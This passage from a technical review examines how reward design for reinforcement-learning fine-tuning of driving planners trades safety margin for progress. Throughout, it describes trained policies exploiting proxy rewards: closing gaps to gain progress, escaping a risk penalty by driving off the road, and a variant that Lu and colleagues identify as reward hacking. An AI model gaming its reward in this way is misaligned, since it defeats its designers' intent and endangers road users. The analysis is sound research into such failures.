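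ReCogDrive has a different fault that also depends on its own earlier driving. Some of its plans move the car forward for half a second and then back again. In an earlier playback test with 286 scenes, when the smaller version planned from the recorded states, only two plans contained a reversal of more than half a metre. When it drove by itself, 528 of its 2,288 plans contained one, so a test of isolated plans would have missed most of these reversals. Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 13 of 2,288.

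Real vehicles have controllers and inertia, so the condition with the controller is more realistic than playback, and the fine-tuned planners did better in that condition. Zhu and colleagues also note that a controller that smooths out a planner's faults is not in itself a flaw of the benchmark. But the experiment shows that a higher score depends on the combination of planner and controller, so a developer who changes the controller can't assume that the improvement will remain.

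A gain can also survive repeated replanning. Plan-R1, the planner from the nuPlan tests described earlier, drove for 15 seconds at a time and replanned ten times a second. Its closed-loop score rose from 0.855 to 0.889 after reinforcement learning in replayed traffic, and its successive plans became more consistent.

### Plans that slow down in a car that speeds up

Zhu and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen-Drive's speed. Under playback, each change of speed has two parts. Let p₀(t) be the speed that the first plan gives for t seconds after it begins, and p₁(t) the same for the second plan, which begins half a second later. The car starts the second plan at speed v₁ = p₀(0.5) and the third at v₂ = p₁(0.5). Therefore

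v₂ − v₁ = [p₀(1.0) − p₀(0.5)] + [p₁(0.5) − p₀(1.0)].

The first bracket is the change in speed already in the first plan. The second is the revision, the difference between the two plans' speeds for the same moment. Suppose the first plan gives 8.0 m/s after half a second and 7.5 m/s after a full second, a slowdown of 0.5 m/s. If the second plan gives 9.7 m/s for the later moment, the revision is +2.2 m/s, and the car speeds up by 1.7 m/s. The same equation holds for every later pair of plans.

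Under playback, the average revision was −0.27 m/s before reinforcement learning and +2.17 m/s after it. A four-second drive contains seven revisions, so after reinforcement learning they added about 15 m/s in total, which the slowdowns within the plans partly offset. With the controller, the average revision after reinforcement learning was +0.58 m/s.

An earlier playback test, on 287 of the scenes, shows why single plans can look cautious. About 83% of the reinforcement-trained planner's plans slowed down between half a second and one second ahead. Yet the planner revised the speed upward all seven times in 196 scenes, and the car finished more than 2 m/s faster than it had started in 249 scenes. For the imitation-trained version, these counts were 1 and 26. In one selected example, the reinforcement-trained planner accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s towards a junction and left the road after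 four seconds. The imitation-trained version came within 4 m of the same point after 12 seconds, at 3.3 m/s.

This looks like a progress bias that grows with each replan, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The researchers changed how the car was moved, and both the scores and the speed revisions changed. They didn't change the revisions alone to test whether that affected the scores. They suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans whose effects appear only under playback, but they haven't tested which variations matter.

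The way playback measures speed may also contribute. It calculates speed from a tenth of a second of the plan, and Qwen-Drive's planned positions became less evenly spaced after reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues instead calculated speed from the distance covered in each half second, the average revision in the earlier test fell from +2.18 to +1.04 m/s, which is still clearly positive. Playback may have given the planner a speed higher than the car's average, and the planner may have continued from that higher speed.

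The evidence for a link to the progress reward is also indirect. Qwen-Drive's reward gave progress a weight of 6 and the TTC check a weight of 4, so a gain of 0.1 in EP could offset TTC failures in an additional 15% of scenes, compared with 10% under PDMS. But Qwen-Drive's reward also favored plans that stayed close to the human path, and nobody retrained the planner with a different progress weight. NoRD was trained directly on PDMS, and its gain persisted in playback, perhaps because of its fixed set of trajectories.

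### An offset that the reward could not detect

Four of the same five researchers came closer to identifying a mechanism in a second study, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They adapted released driving models to a new vehicle, using data from one 13.2 km drive through a city centre. They trained their planner, SimWAM, further by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a "trajectory reward", which scores a complete plan. This reward is a version of EPDMS with extra gates for stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic.

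The closed-loop test used 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the released planner had failed on them in open loop. A video-generation model produced the camera images, the planner replanned about every half second, and other road users repeated their recorded movements. The reinforcement-learning figures below are averages over three training runs. The last column shows how much the speed in the first part of a plan exceeded the speed reported to the planner.

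| Training | Open-loop score | Success | At-fault collisions | Stalls | Speed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 10.0% | 0.18 m/s |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.64 m/s |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.70 m/s |
| Trajectory reward without imitation | not reported | 62.6% | 24.8% | 1.1% | not reported |

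After imitation, the trajectory reward raised the open-loop score and lowered the success rate. The researchers measured the offset by keeping the camera images fixed and changing only the reported speed. To test whether the reward could detect such an offset, they made the first part of the human driver's trajectory 1 m/s faster in 300 training scenes and left the path and the later speeds unchanged. The score changed by less than 0.001 on average.

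The car drives only the first part of each plan before the next plan replaces it, and that part hardly affects the reward. By the same arithmetic as before, an offset of 0.70 m/s at each of seven replans shortens the gap by about 10 m if nothing in the scene makes the planner slow down. The released planner's offset of 0.18 m/s shortens it by less than 3 m. These figures are illustrations, because the researchers didn't measure the gaps.

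The result of changing the reward supports their diagnosis. When they applied the same scoring formula to the path the car drove over several replans, instead of to the single plan, the success rate rose to 94.4%. The progress term kept the same weight, so in this experiment rewarding progress did much less harm when the reward also covered the consequences of replanning.

The study is weaker evidence that a progress reward creates the bias. Most of the offset came from imitation, and the trajectory reward added only 0.06 m/s. The progress score fell slightly during reinforcement learning, from 0.908 to 0.896, and most of the gain in the open-loop score came from comfort. The reward did not remove an existing bias, but the results don't show that it rewarded the planner for driving faster.

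The last row of the table fits a progress bias better. With no imitation stage in between, training on the trajectory reward nearly eliminated stalls, but collisions rose more than fivefold. Zhu and colleagues say that this policy's first planned segment is also faster than its input speed, but they don't say by how much. A planner that stalls less has more chances to collide, so the result may reflect both a real gain in mobility and a loss of caution.

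The differences are also small in absolute terms. The rise in collisions from 7.8% to 12.2% is four more collisions in 90 events. When the researchers repeated the training on NAVSIM data and tested 180 other events, the success rate rose from 88.3% to 89.6% with the trajectory reward, and collisions fell from 4.4% to 3.1%. The reward therefore doesn't always cause the failure seen on the city drive.

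### High NAVSIM scores, low AlpaSim scores

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Lao Siji*, their entry in the 2026 AlpaSim competition. They ran several planners on 433 closed-loop scenes and listed the planners' NAVSIM scores alongside the results. They built their own planner, also called Lao Siji, from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

An AlpaSim drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 m sideways from the route. Otherwise its score rises with progress and reaches 1 at 80% of the distance the human driver covered.

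| Planner | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM PDMS | AlpaSim score | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| garage | Yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |
| openpilot | No | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |

The three planners with the highest PDMS have the three lowest AlpaSim scores. Replanning alone does not explain the difference. AlpaSim's cameras and image timing differ from those used to train the planners, its scenes are reconstructions, and the drives come from another dataset. The two leading planners had trained in the simulator, and a rule-based speed layer also helped Lao Siji. Gao and colleagues had only six planners, two of them trained in the simulator, so they present the comparison as an observation and calculate no correlation. They also note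 that the low scores partly reflect the unfamiliar setting.

The failures are also better evidence about steering than about following distance. Among the planners not trained in the simulator, leaving the road or route caused 2.5 to 3.8 times as many zero scores as front collisions did. *LaWanle*, by an overlapping team, also reports failed turns. Small following gaps would lower an AlpaSim score only if they led to a collision, because the score contains no TTC or headway term.

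Closed-loop scores can favour progress too. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, a different closed-loop benchmark. Of the NAVSIM subscores, EP was the best single predictor of the Bench2Drive score, while the collision subscore correlated less strongly, at 0.45. One reason is that Bench2Drive cuts a planner's score for driving too slowly or running out of time. SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, scored 99.5 on NAVSIM's collision term but lost points in closed loop for driving too slowly. A higher closed-loop score can therefore reflect more progress without a larger safety margin.

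Separate figures for safety and progress are more useful. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), the planner Alpamayo 1.5 chose among eight candidate plans by their estimated open-loop quality. In AlpaSim, this increased progress and the average score and reduced road departures, but it also slightly increased collisions. The method selects plans without fine-tuning the planner, so the result shows only that selecting individually good plans can increase both progress and collisions.

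*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports the opposite trade-off in its developers' own AlpaSim tests, where safety improved but progress fell from 54.0% to 48.0%. The reinforcement-trained version had an at-fault close-encounter rate of 11.0%. However, the rate of all close encounters, regardless of fault, rose modestly, so a score that counts only at-fault events would not show a possible loss of margin.

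### What simulated traffic does to the margin

Replayed traffic can make a careful policy look dangerous. Suppose the human driver starts from a traffic light, and the car 3 m behind starts one second later, both accelerating at 2 m/s². If the ego vehicle starts 2.5 seconds later than the human did, the replayed follower hits it almost as soon as it moves, whereas a real driver would have waited. In tests for Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues made the policy stop exactly where the human had and wait exactly as long. This brought no clear improvement, partly because a late start after a correct stop led to this kind of collision. Tests with replayed traffic therefore favour a policy that keeps up with the recording, even where a slower start would be safe.

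Replay can also exaggerate the danger of driving early. Over three training runs, Lao Siji caused 44 front collisions. The researchers knew the human driver's timing for 35 of them, and in 31 of those the policy was ahead of the human by a median of 2.0 seconds. Crossing traffic continued as if the ego vehicle were still waiting, whereas some real drivers would have braked. The policy still created the conflict, but the simulation can't show whether it would have ended in a crash or a near miss.

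This haste may have come from a training target that could only move the planned car forwards along its path. The target restored speed where the policy lagged behind with nothing to yield to. The speed layer may also have contributed, and no experiment removed these two influences alone. Gao and colleagues do not give the timing for drives without a collision, so the policy may have been early in those too.

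In other situations, replay makes a policy look safer than it is. The recorded drivers had already reacted to the human in the ego vehicle. If they made room for the human's lane change, a policy that changes lanes at the same moment gets the same room, even if drivers would not have made room for the policy. *DriveMLP* proposes a related explanation for the scores of imitation-trained planners. The movements of nearby cars contain clues about what the human driver did, and a planner can learn to follow them. These clues remain valid when the cars repeat the recording but not when they react to the planner.

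The scores are consistent with this explanation. On a standard nuPlan test set, the PLUTO planner scored 88.9 in replayed traffic and 78.1 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.9 to 82.8. DriveMLP, which learned by driving in replayed traffic, had a smaller drop, from 90.4 to 86.5. These are combined scores, so they don't isolate the effect of smaller gaps.

Reactive traffic can hide a loss of safety margin because the car behind brakes after a close cut-in and reopens the gap. A gap measured a few seconds later would look ordinary. Recording the smallest gap and the rear car's hardest braking would reveal more than a collision count or an average headway.

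Whether traffic was replayed or reactive doesn't explain the playback reversals. In their earlier tests, Zhu and colleagues ran Qwen-Drive in both. After reinforcement learning, at-fault collisions rose from 11 scenes to 72 in replayed traffic and from 13 to 57 in reactive traffic. Road departures rose from 28 to 111 in replayed traffic and from 28 to 118 in reactive traffic.

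## Rewriting the reward

PDMS lets a policy gain distance by accepting a higher risk of failing a check or by using up spare TTC. Run-then-Walk addresses this by replacing PDMS late in training. Other designers keep progress in the reward throughout training and change how it combines with safety.

### Progress paid only to plans that pass

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, add a bonus that only a fully compliant plan can earn. In their planner, a vision-language model proposes a path of eight positions, and a smaller network then shifts each position by up to 5 m lengthwise and 3 m sideways. The reward for the last round of reinforcement learning on that network is

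R = PDMS + λ × pass × EP × (2 − EP),

where pass is 1 if the plan meets the collision, road, TTC and comfort checks and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

The bonus increases the reward a plan loses when it fails a check. Under PDMS alone, raising EP from 0.8 to 0.9 offsets TTC failures in another 10% of scenes. With λ at 1, a plan that fails the TTC check also loses a bonus of nearly 1, so the same gain in EP offsets failures in only about 5% of scenes. The crash risk that this gain offsets falls less, from 4.3% to 3.7%, because a crash already reduced PDMS to zero without the bonus.

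For plans that pass every check, however, the bonus strengthens the incentive to use up spare safety margin. Raising the progress score from 0.8 to 0.9 now adds 0.072 to the reward instead of 0.042, while spare TTC still adds nothing.

The measured effect is very small. Ma and colleagues trained four versions from the same starting point, changing only λ. On NAVSIM's standard test, PDMS was 88.74 without the bonus, 88.75 with λ at 0.5, 88.84 with λ at 1 and 88.72 with λ at 2. They give no error range for the largest gain, 0.101 points, but the 95% intervals in two of their similar comparisons were 0.34 and 0.41 points wide, so the gain may well be chance. They also report no subscores for the four versions, so it is unclear whether safety or progress changed.

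They then tried heavier penalties, subtracting up to one more point for a collision and another for leaving the road. This didn't reduce either failure. Out of 12,146 scenes, those with a collision score below 1 rose from 204 to 208, and those with a road departure rose from 497 to 502. When they instead applied the penalty to the network that sets the car's heading, the counts were 201 and 522. The heavier penalties likely failed because a plan that leaves the road already scored zero and came last in its group, so deducting more didn't give the policy a better plan to copy.

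The scaling Ma and colleagues use in training may matter more than the bonus. GRPO usually scales within each scene, but they use one scaling factor for the whole batch of scenes when they train the position network, so a scene whose plans hardly differ has little effect on the policy. All four versions used this scaling, so comparing them can't show what it contributed.

### One pair of plans, scored again

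To protect margin above the threshold, the reward has to rise with the margin. Suppose two plans pass every PDMS check. The faster one has an EP of 1.0 and a lowest TTC of 1.5 s, and the slower one has an EP of 0.9 and a lowest TTC of 3 s. The table shows their scores under three versions of the TTC term. The graded version is TTC divided by 5 s, capped at 1, so the faster plan gets 0.3 and the slower plan 0.6. The last column keeps the weights of progress and comfort at 5 and 2.

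| TTC term | Faster plan | Slower plan | TTC weight above which the slower plan wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at 0.9 s | 1.000 | 0.958 | none |
| Pass or fail at 2 s | 0.583 | 0.958 | 0.5 |
| Graded up to 5 s | 0.708 | 0.792 | 1.67 |

Under the ordinary pass-or-fail term, no weight changes the ranking of the two plans, because both get the same subscore. Moving the threshold to 2 s reverses the ranking at a low weight, but a faster plan with a TTC of 2.1 s would again score higher. The graded term reverses the ranking once its weight exceeds a third of the weight of progress. At the usual weight of 5, the slower plan scores higher as long as its EP is less than 0.3 below the faster plan's.

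Under GRPO, a small change in weight around the crossing point can reverse the training signal. If a group contains only these two plans, the faster one gets an advantage of +1 when the graded term has a weight of 1.6 and −1 when the weight is 1.7. Setting the weight slightly too low therefore gives nearly the same training signal as leaving the term out.

### Layers and graded margins

*RefineDrive* combines a gate with graded margins. Let F be 1 if a plan passes the collision, road and TTC checks, and 0 otherwise. Let P be its progress score, and let S be a safety score between 0 and 1. The reward is

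R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P.

A plan that fails any check earns only S, which is at most 1, while a plan that passes every check earns between 2 and 2.75. A failing plan therefore ranks below every passing plan, however far it travels.

The safety score covers clearance from obstacles, time to collision and distance from the road edge. For each one, the scorer finds the smallest margin along the plan and rescales it to between 0 and 1. It combines this with the time of the first violation, so a plan that first commits a violation after three seconds scores higher than one that does so after one second. The least bad plan in a group therefore scores highest even when every plan fails.

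The strict ranking holds only when the outcome is certain. Suppose a passing plan has a safety score of 0.8 and a failing one gets 0.5. An extra 0.1 of EP adds 0.025 to the reward, and a failure lowers it by about 2.1, so the faster plan has the higher average reward if its added risk of failure is below 1.2%. This threshold is still much stricter than the one under PDMS.

Whether the slower plan in the rescored pair gets the higher reward depends on settings that *RefineDrive* doesn't publish. For passing plans, the safety score as a whole has a weight of 0.5 and progress has 0.25. If the TTC margin is graded over a 5 s range and the other margins are equal, the slower plan scores higher only when the TTC margin makes up more than a sixth of the safety score. With three equally weighted factors, each split evenly between margin and time of violation, that share is exactly a sixth and the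 two plans tie.

The experiments compare this reward with PDMS by using each to train the same starting policy. Before reinforcement learning, the planner went through a correction stage in which the researchers collected its failed plans. For each one, they searched a bank of human trajectories for a similar trajectory that was safe in the same scene, and trained the planner to produce it. All figures are NAVSIM scores out of 100.

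| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | TTC check | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Imitation, correction | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Imitation, correction, PDMS reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Imitation, correction, layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Imitation, layered reward | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

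Progress rose by 5.2 points with both the PDMS reward and the layered reward, but the TTC score fell by 1.0 with the PDMS reward and didn't fall with the layered one. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that a different reward can keep the gain in progress without the loss on a safety check.

The last row limits that conclusion, because the layered reward didn't protect safety without the correction stage. The TTC score fell from 95.4 to 94.1 and the collision score from 98.6 to 97.8, while progress rose by 7.7 points. The correction stage may have given the policy safer plans for the reward to reinforce, but no experiment tests this.

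*RefineDrive* computes clearance and time-to-collision margins during training but reports only pass rates afterwards, so the size of the trained planner's margins is unknown. The reward also leaves out driving direction and lane keeping. On an extended NAVSIM test, the planner scored 98.1 for driving direction and 94.4 for lane keeping, while five of the six planners in the comparison scored at least 99.2 and 96.0. *RefineDrive* gives no scores for these measures from before reinforcement learning, so the layered reward may not be the cause of the lower scores.

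### Penalising danger before contact

A policy receives a collision penalty only when it is too late to brake. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for the situations that precede a collision. They train a policy from scratch in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, so their work concerns reward design more than fine-tuning.

For a car behind another in the same lane, they begin with a worst case. The lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the ego vehicle accelerates for a reaction time ρ and then brakes gently. With the ego vehicle's speed v, the lead car's speed u, acceleration a, gentle braking b and hard braking B, the gap that the ego vehicle needs is

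r = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

If we count only the lengthwise gap d, the penalty is [(d / r)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴. It is 1 at contact, 0.06 when the gap equals r, and close to zero beyond that.

This term separates the two plans in the earlier car-following example, which PDMS ranks only by distance travelled. Abouelazm and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 s, a to 6 m/s², b to 4 m/s² and B to 8 m/s². The plan that holds 20 m/s ends 10 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s but needs a gap of about 52 m, so its penalty is 0.99. The plan that slows to 15 m/s ends with a gap of 25 m and needs 26 m, so its penalty is 0.08.

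Their reward weights this penalty at 0.5 and progress at 1, with progress measured as speed divided by the maximum speed. If the maximum is 20 m/s, holding speed earns 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 at that moment, and the slower plan earns 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. Holding speed would earn more if the penalty's weight fell below about 0.27.

For vehicles whose paths cross, they use TTC on a logarithmic scale:

penalty = −log₁₀ [max(0.1, min(TTC / 7 s, 1))].

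Halving the TTC anywhere between 0.7 and 7 s adds 0.30 to the penalty. Replacing the straight line with this curve barely changes the weight at which the rescored pair switches order, which is now 1.66.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the policy at junctions that had no traffic lights and weren't used in training. The table compares the full reward with a version that lacks only the risk term. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

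| Density | Collisions | Road departures | Time-outs | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 0.5% → 0.0% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 1.0% → 0.0% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The risk term cut collisions by 16 to 24 percentage points without making the car stall. But road departures, which had almost disappeared, increased again, offsetting 38% to 54% of that reduction. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off. It may also be a loophole, since a car can escape the penalty for being near other vehicles by driving off the road. The penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as the penalty for a collision, so the policy wasn't simply choosing the ending with the smaller penalty.

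These policies still crashed in 19.6% to 38.8% of their drives, and the study doesn't report their following distances. The results are good evidence that an early warning in the reward can prevent collisions for a weak policy. A fine-tuned policy that rarely crashes has less to gain, and the study didn't measure whether its following distance would grow.

Time-to-collision (TTC) terms don't detect tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this with a headway term. In its fast-driving mode, the reward includes 2 × f(TTC) + 3 × g(headway), where g follows the distribution of headways in recorded human car-following, so very short and very long headways earn little. This rewards the policy for keeping a typical human gap, but if many of the recorded drivers tailgated, it would reward tailgating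 too.

### Capping progress

A cap stops paying for distance beyond a chosen point. The choice of that point largely determines what the cap protects.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), an offline RL method, caps progress at the distance the car would cover at the local speed limit. For each tenth of a second, it multiplies progress by factors for road position, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision (TTC) and comfort, then subtracts penalties for near-critical situations. The cap removes the reward for speeding, while the TTC factor discourages following too closely at a legal speed, which the cap doesn't affect.

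The cap also leaves the penalty for a crash unchanged. A 3.2 s stretch earns −5 in total if the vehicle collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre. If full progress earns 1 point per step and the other factors are at their maximum, a perfect stretch earns about 27.5 points after discounting. Raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 would then offset a crash risk of about 9%, twice the risk it would offset under PDMS. This calculation ignores everything after the stretch, as well as separate penalties that keep the policy near situations the data cover.

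*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) sets both the target speed and the speed limit to the highest speed in the human's recorded drive, plus a tolerance. This prevents the policy from driving much faster than the human did in that scene, but the human may have reached that speed only on an empty stretch, and the policy could hold it where the human slowed down.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) divides the progress reward by speed, so that faster vehicles don't earn more just for covering more ground. A separate term keeps each vehicle near an assigned target speed. The method trains vehicles for simulated highway traffic, which is meant to include both slow and fast drivers.

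Capping the progress reward at a share of human progress would more directly address the trade-off in the car-following example. AlpaSim's competition score already has such a cap, at 80% of the distance the human covered. If the human covered 80 m, progress beyond 64 m adds no reward. The plan that holds speed covers 80 m and the plan that slows down covers 65 m, so both earn full progress. Any graded safety term, however small its weight, then gives the plan with the larger gap a higher total reward.

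Below the cap, a policy can still earn more reward by trading safety margin for progress. PDMS already caps EP at 1, but planners usually start fine-tuning well below that, and the losses in TTC scores described above happened despite the cap. A lower cap would remove more of the incentive, but it would also give full progress reward to driving that may be slower than people want.

### Rewards built on human judgement

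Designers who can't write down what good driving is can ask people to judge it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, ITERS. A user watches a partly trained agent, marks stretches of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong with them. A neural network learns to recognise them, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training. In the highway task, the original reward left out lane changes, and the feedback marked any stretch with more than two lane changes within five steps. Software simulated the user's feedback in all three test environments, so the method wasn't tested with people who disagree or miss things.

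A later paper, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to emergency braking. It generates rewards for recorded camera images of pedestrian crossings. The "human-aligned" labels come from a formula that the researchers designed, not from human ratings. A network identifies pedestrians, vehicles and crossings in each image, and the formula checks for three warning signs: a pedestrian on the road, a crossing partly hidden by other vehicles, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. If the combined risk passes a threshold, a danger flag c switches from 0 to 1.

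With v for speed and d for the distance to the pedestrian, the reward is

R = μv × (1 − c) − (ζv² / (d + ε) + η × hit) × c − ξ(Δv)²,

where hit is 1 in a collision, Δv is the change in speed between steps, and the Greek letters are constants. While the flag is off, speed earns points. When it switches on, speed earns nothing and costs more as the pedestrian gets closer. Halving the speed cuts that cost to a quarter. In a flagged scene, the policy therefore can't trade danger for progress at any weight.

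Asodia and colleagues labelled 22,101 simulated driving steps this way and used them to train policies with three offline RL methods, IQL, CQL and Behavioral Proximal Policy Optimization (BPPO). BPPO starts from an imitation policy and limits how far each update can move it. The table shows results from tests in which a large van hid the crossing. Each range spans three levels of pedestrian traffic, with 100 drives at each level. The stopping distance appears to be the gap the car left when it stopped. If so, this is one of the few studies that report a safety margin in metres.

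| Method | Success | Collisions | Time-outs | Average stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 91–96% | 1–5% | 2–6% | 4.1–4.4 m |
| CQL | 42–66% | 0–3% | 31–58% | 4.8–6.1 m |
| BPPO | 91–96% | 4–9% | 0% | 2.8–3.3 m |

The same labels produced one car that often never reached its goal, one that stopped at about 3 m and hit more pedestrians, and one in between, so a reward formula alone doesn't determine the safety margin. The labels also matter. When a vision-language model supplied them instead, BPPO's average stopping distance fell to 1.1 m and its collision rate rose to between 13% and 40%.

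The reward works only if its danger flag is accurate. The researchers compared the flag with one human annotator's judgements on 1,315 images from real driving. The flag switched on in 28.9% of the 318 images that the annotator called unsafe and 23.6% of the 997 that the annotator called safe, so it barely distinguished the two groups. The annotator was sometimes wrong, and in one image missed a pedestrian behind a road sign. But the flag also missed a pedestrian in plain view, possibly because of the road markings under the person's feet. In an image like that, the car gets a higher reward for driving faster towards a pedestrian.

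Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use actual ratings. In a Waymo benchmark, human raters scored up to three possible trajectories for each scene. A new plan's Rater Feedback Score depends on how close it comes to a highly rated trajectory. Lu and colleagues found two loopholes in using that score as a reward:

- The score checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so the car can do something implausible in between.
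- It counts only the best match among the rated trajectories, so a policy can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to imitate.

They closed the gap in time by checking the plan at every second from one to five. To close the other loophole, they replaced the best match with a weighted sum. If yₚ is the rating of trajectory p and dₚ measures how closely the plan matches it, from 0 to 1, the reward at each checkpoint is

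R = Σ wₚ × yₚ × dₚ, with wₚ = exp(τyₚ) / Σ exp(τy).

The weights depend only on the ratings, so the policy can't change them by moving towards one trajectory. Suppose two trajectories have ratings of 9 and 6. Under the original rule, perfectly matching either one earns its full rating. With τ at 0.3, perfectly matching only the better one earns 6.4, and only the worse one earns 1.7.

The planner scored 7.70 on 100 held-out driving sequences before reinforcement learning. Training on the original score raised this to 7.99, and training on the altered reward raised it to 8.21. Adding the extra checkpoints alone gave 7.97, and changing the sum alone, with τ at 1, gave 8.15. The extra checkpoints may have improved driving between three and five seconds, but the researchers tested every version with the original score, which measures driving only at those two times. They also used held-out results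 to choose the best training checkpoint and the value of τ, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on fresh data.

Changing the reward formula didn't stop the exploitation. In one variant, every plan in a group pursued the same manoeuvre, such as turning or braking. This variant's score on the training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.16, while its held-out score fell. Lu and colleagues identify this as reward hacking. Their main version, which includes plans for eight different manoeuvres in each group, showed less of this problem.

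The ratings also don't protect a safety margin directly. Raters may well have marked down trajectories that passed too close to someone, but the reward measures distance from a rated path, not from the pedestrian. It allows some tolerance around that path, so a plan can pass closer to a pedestrian than the path the raters approved without lowering its reward.

### New proxies and stalled cars

The main objection to all of these changes is that each new term is another proxy that a policy can learn to exploit. The results above partly support this objection. The risk term reduced collisions but brought back road departures, and the danger flag did not account for a visible pedestrian. Reward hacking occurred in Lu and colleagues' variant even after they had closed the two known loopholes.

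The objection is weaker as an argument for keeping PDMS, which is also a proxy and has a known fault. A graded margin at least rewards the policy for keeping a gap that PDMS gives no credit for. It would be more useful to require that a new reward be tested against a measure it doesn't contain. *RefineDrive*'s pass rates and Lu and colleagues' rater scores overlap heavily with what their policies trained on, so neither can reveal much about a new loophole.

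A heavy enough penalty could also teach the car to stand still. Gajcin and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid that loses a point for each step forward, gains one point for reaching the goal and loses nothing for turning. It learns to turn on the spot forever. CQL's time-outs in the braking tests look similar, but IQL and BPPO rarely or never timed out with the same labels, so the penalty can't be the whole cause. Leaving out the progress term doesn't always stall a planner either. Li and colleagues trained a planner, ZTRS, on safety terms alone, and it kept moving but covered much less ground.

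Designers have tried several ways to keep the policy from standing still. Abouelazm and colleagues give progress the same weight as risk, because they expect an agent with a low weight on progress to stay stationary. *Beyond Policy Support* keeps most of its quality factors at 0.1 or above, so that poor driving shrinks the reward for progress without turning it negative. Ma and colleagues add a bonus for good plans, which gives the policy no reason to stop.

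*CORAL* (2026), a method for urban driving, penalises waiting itself. It gives no progress reward below 0.2 m/s, and once the car has waited too long, it adds a penalty that grows over four seconds to 1 point per step. At 20 steps a second, the full penalty subtracts 20 points for each further second of waiting, before weighting and discounting.

Penalizing waiting can bring back the original problem. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car behind an obstacle that blocks the road. A person would wait, but if the car loses points for every step it waits, the loss eventually exceeds the collision penalty, and hitting the obstacle scores better. They therefore end an overlong drive without any penalty, since a car at a busy junction may have to wait a long time. Their policies never timed out with the risk term in place, but the tests used junctions where traffic kept moving.

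Both approaches still combine safety and progress in one sum, so the designer has to find weights that suit both an empty road and a crowded crossing. Some methods avoid this by setting a limit on danger and maximising progress within that limit.

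## Holding the policy to a reference or a safety limit

A developer can leave a flawed reward unchanged and limit how far the policy is optimized for it. Some limits keep the policy close to an earlier one, while others cap a separate measure of danger.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

Many fine-tuning methods, including the one Ye and colleagues use, subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single scene, training maximises

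Σ π(a|s) R(s, a) − β Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)],

where R is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the exponential reweighting described earlier for offline learning, with π_ref in place of the logged drivers.

In the car-following example, the plan that holds speed scores 1 on PDMS and the plan that slows down scores 0.92, a difference of 0.078. Fine-tuning therefore multiplies the odds of holding speed by exp(0.078 / β), which is above 1 for every β. A stronger penalty of this kind reduces the shift towards the smaller gap but cannot reverse it.

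Suppose the reference policy holds speed in 20% of such scenes. Holding speed leaves a final gap of 10 m, while slowing down leaves 25 m.

| Penalty strength β | Plans that hold speed | Average final gap | Plans that hold speed after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20% | 22.0 m | 20% |
| 1 | 21% | 21.8 m | 27% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 19.7 m | 93% |
| 0.02 | 93% | 11.1 m | over 99% |

The last column assumes the developer repeats the fine-tuning, each time using the latest policy as the new reference. Five rounds at a β of 0.1 shift the policy as far as one round at 0.02. Run-then-Walk also replaces its reference policy between stages, but it changes the reward at the same time.

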